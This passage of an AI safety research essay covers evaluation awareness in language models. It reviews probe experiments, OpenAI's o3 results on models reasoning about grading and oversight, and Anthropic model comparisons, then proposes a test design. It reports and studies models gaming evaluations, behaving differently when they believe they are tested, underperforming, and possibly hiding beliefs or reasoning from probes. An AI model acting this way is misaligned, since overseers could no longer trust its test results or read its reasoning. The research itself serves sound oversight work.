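Nayan and colleagues found a gap of this kind in models that nobody had trained against a probe. When they reworded prompts, the models' answers about whether they were being tested could fall below chance, while linear probes still distinguished tests from deployment with AUROCs above 0.98. Steering also changed the results on three other tasks, whereas random directions did not, so the model could use the information in some settings even though it did not rely on it when asked about being tested. Across the models, only one of 15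 correlations between measures of awareness was statistically significant. Given what Devbunova found, some of the probes' accuracy may come from layout.

Training for readability has been tested in one small experiment, on lying. In the forum post *Inverting the Most Forbidden Technique*, the author fitted a linear probe for deception to Llama 3.1 8B, using role-playing scenarios that gave the model an incentive to lie. The author then fine-tuned the model on the same examples to reduce the probe's classification loss. This amounts to a truth-tracking target for deception, since it rewards a high reading on lies and a low one on honest answers. A KL penalty preserved the model's general behaviour. In earlier attempts without it, the model quickly stopped producing coherent text.

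After the fine-tuning, the probe was better at detecting lies in role-playing examples held back from training, but worse at detecting deception produced in other ways. Before the fine-tuning, it had worked well on basic factual questions that the model was told to answer honestly or dishonestly, and reasonably well on another set of scenarios with an incentive to lie. It had never been useful on scenarios about insider trading.

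The author suspects, at odds of five to one, that training strengthened some feature of the role-playing examples that is not meaningfully related to deception. The more hopeful explanation is that the model learned to display one real kind of deception that is rare in the other datasets. Halving the rank of the LoRA adapter, which limits how much training can change the model, recovered some but not all of the lost generality.

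A reader asked what would happen if the probe pointed in a random direction, which would be a useful control. If fine-tuning made that probe accurate too, it would show that training can create a readable label in whatever direction the developer chooses, whether or not the label is related to why the model lies. The author reports no test of whether the new representation affected the model's behaviour, so the unused-signal problem remains open. For evaluation awareness, the experiment's result suggests that training on a few kinds of test could make the belief more readable on those and less readable on the rest, including ones the developer has not thought of.

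Developers can also train how a model acts on the belief that it is being tested. *Eval Cooperativeness Mitigates Evaluation Gaming in LLMs* describes training models on synthetic documents about cooperating with evaluators, which means helping them form accurate beliefs about how the model behaves in deployment. In five of seven settings, this closed 70% to 100% of the gap between behaviour in evaluation and in deployment. With GPT-4.1-mini, a gap of 5% fell to zero, while documents that taught the opposite widened it to 20%. A model trained this way can still know that it is being tested, which is an advantage if developers can't reliably remove that belief.

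### Why a model might keep the distinction

If the hypothesis about repeated refitting is right, a model is more likely to hide a belief it needs than to lose it. It may well need to recognise tests, because an accurate belief about how a task will be graded helps it earn reward.

OpenAI observed this ability growing during training. As reinforcement learning improved o3's capabilities, before any safety training, the model increasingly reasoned about grading and oversight. On alignment evaluations, the share of responses that mentioned being in one rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though the training included no alignment environments. Signs of evaluation awareness also became more common in a scenario where the researchers told the model that it was in an evaluation and that a high score would block its deployment. They did not become more common in a second version, where a low score would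 block deployment and the model had no reason to underperform. *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5* gives much the same explanation, that recognising an alignment test helps a model choose the behaviour that gets a higher reward.

A constant-target probe loss would conflict with this reward, and a model could satisfy both by hiding the distinction from the probe. A truth-tracking target conflicts less, because the model can keep the distinction where the probe can read it.

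One of OpenAI's results shows how hard it is to check for hiding. In the scenario about falsified logs, reasoning about grading and oversight fell from 54.9% of responses late in capability training to 2.7% in the released o3, while misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers can't yet tell whether the model learned to act well for better reasons or has the same reasons as before and learned not to write them down.

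Training need not make a model's good behaviour depend on recognising a test. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, but not Claude Opus 4.5, on artificial scenarios that resembled alignment tests and offered an opportunity to misbehave. The two models mentioned being tested about equally often. Steering against evaluation awareness increased misbehaviour in Sonnet 4.5 but had little effect on it in Opus 4.5. The forum post's tentative explanation is that Opus 4.5 relied less on the thought of being tested as a reminder to behave well. Other differences between the models could also explain the result, but it is what one would expect if a model still believed it was being tested and no longer depended on that belief to behave well.

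### A proposed test

The following design is the author's own proposal. It would start with two model organisms that behave differently in tests than outside them. In one, the behaviour should depend on written reasoning, and in the other it should be a reflex. The design includes both kinds because training on reports worked in the first and failed in the second.

Researchers would train copies of each organism in four ways: on written reports about its situation, with a frozen probe in the loss, with an updated probe in the loss, and on synthetic documents. Each method would have a constant version, which teaches the model that it is always deployed, and a truth-tracking version. The truth-tracking data should include prompts that don't reveal whether they are tests, with a known fraction drawn from tests, so researchers can check the model's calibration. As in the test suggested for harmfulness,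 another copy would train against a probe fitted to shuffled labels. With five random seeds each, these nine setups come to 45 runs per organism.

Signs of a test fall into families, such as explicit statements, exam-style layouts, placeholder web addresses, visible grading scripts and mentions of an auditor. Training should hold out whole families, not just a few examples from each, because the experiment on lying looked successful until its author tried other kinds of deception. Within each family, layout and context should vary separately. Holding out each of the five families in turn would require 225 runs per organism, so a first attempt might hold out the same two families in every run.

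The main measurement would be how much more often the organism shows its test-only behaviour in tests than in deployment, using the held-out families. With 1,000 prompts of each kind and a rate near 30%, the standard error of this gap is about two percentage points. Researchers would then refit probes on each finished copy, check them on the held-out families, and remove the direction they find to see whether the gap changes. For copies with a constant target, the combinations would suggest different explanations:

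| Gap in behaviour | Refit probe detects tests | Effect of removing its direction | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | No | Not applicable | The model no longer holds the belief |
| Closed | Yes | None | The model recognises tests but does not act on this |
| Open | Yes | Gap closes | The belief is still in use |
| Open | Yes | None | The behaviour depends on something the probe does not read |
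| Open | No | Not applicable | The belief is unreadable, or the behaviour is a reflex |

If the model still uses the belief, the training probe's reading on the held-out tests shows why. A low reading means that training hid the belief from the probe, while a high reading means that training did not carry over to the cues in those tests. If the gap closes, researchers should also run the belief-depth tests, because a belief may disappear on simple prompts but return under pressure.

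Copies trained to track the truth need a different standard, because a correct belief gives a model no reason to behave the same way in tests and deployment. Their training would be successful if the refit probe were calibrated on the held-out families and steering along its direction changed behaviour about as much as it did before training. If the probe's readings become more accurate but steering has less effect, training has produced a correct signal that the model does not use.

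The case for training on internals would be stronger if training with updated probes closed the gap on held-out cues more often than training on reports did, and if the gap stayed closed after further ordinary fine-tuning. It would be weaker if the probe-trained copies more often kept using a belief that their training probe no longer detected, especially if this became more common in longer runs. If synthetic documents closed the gap as well as updated probes did, developers could train on documents and keep every probe for checking.
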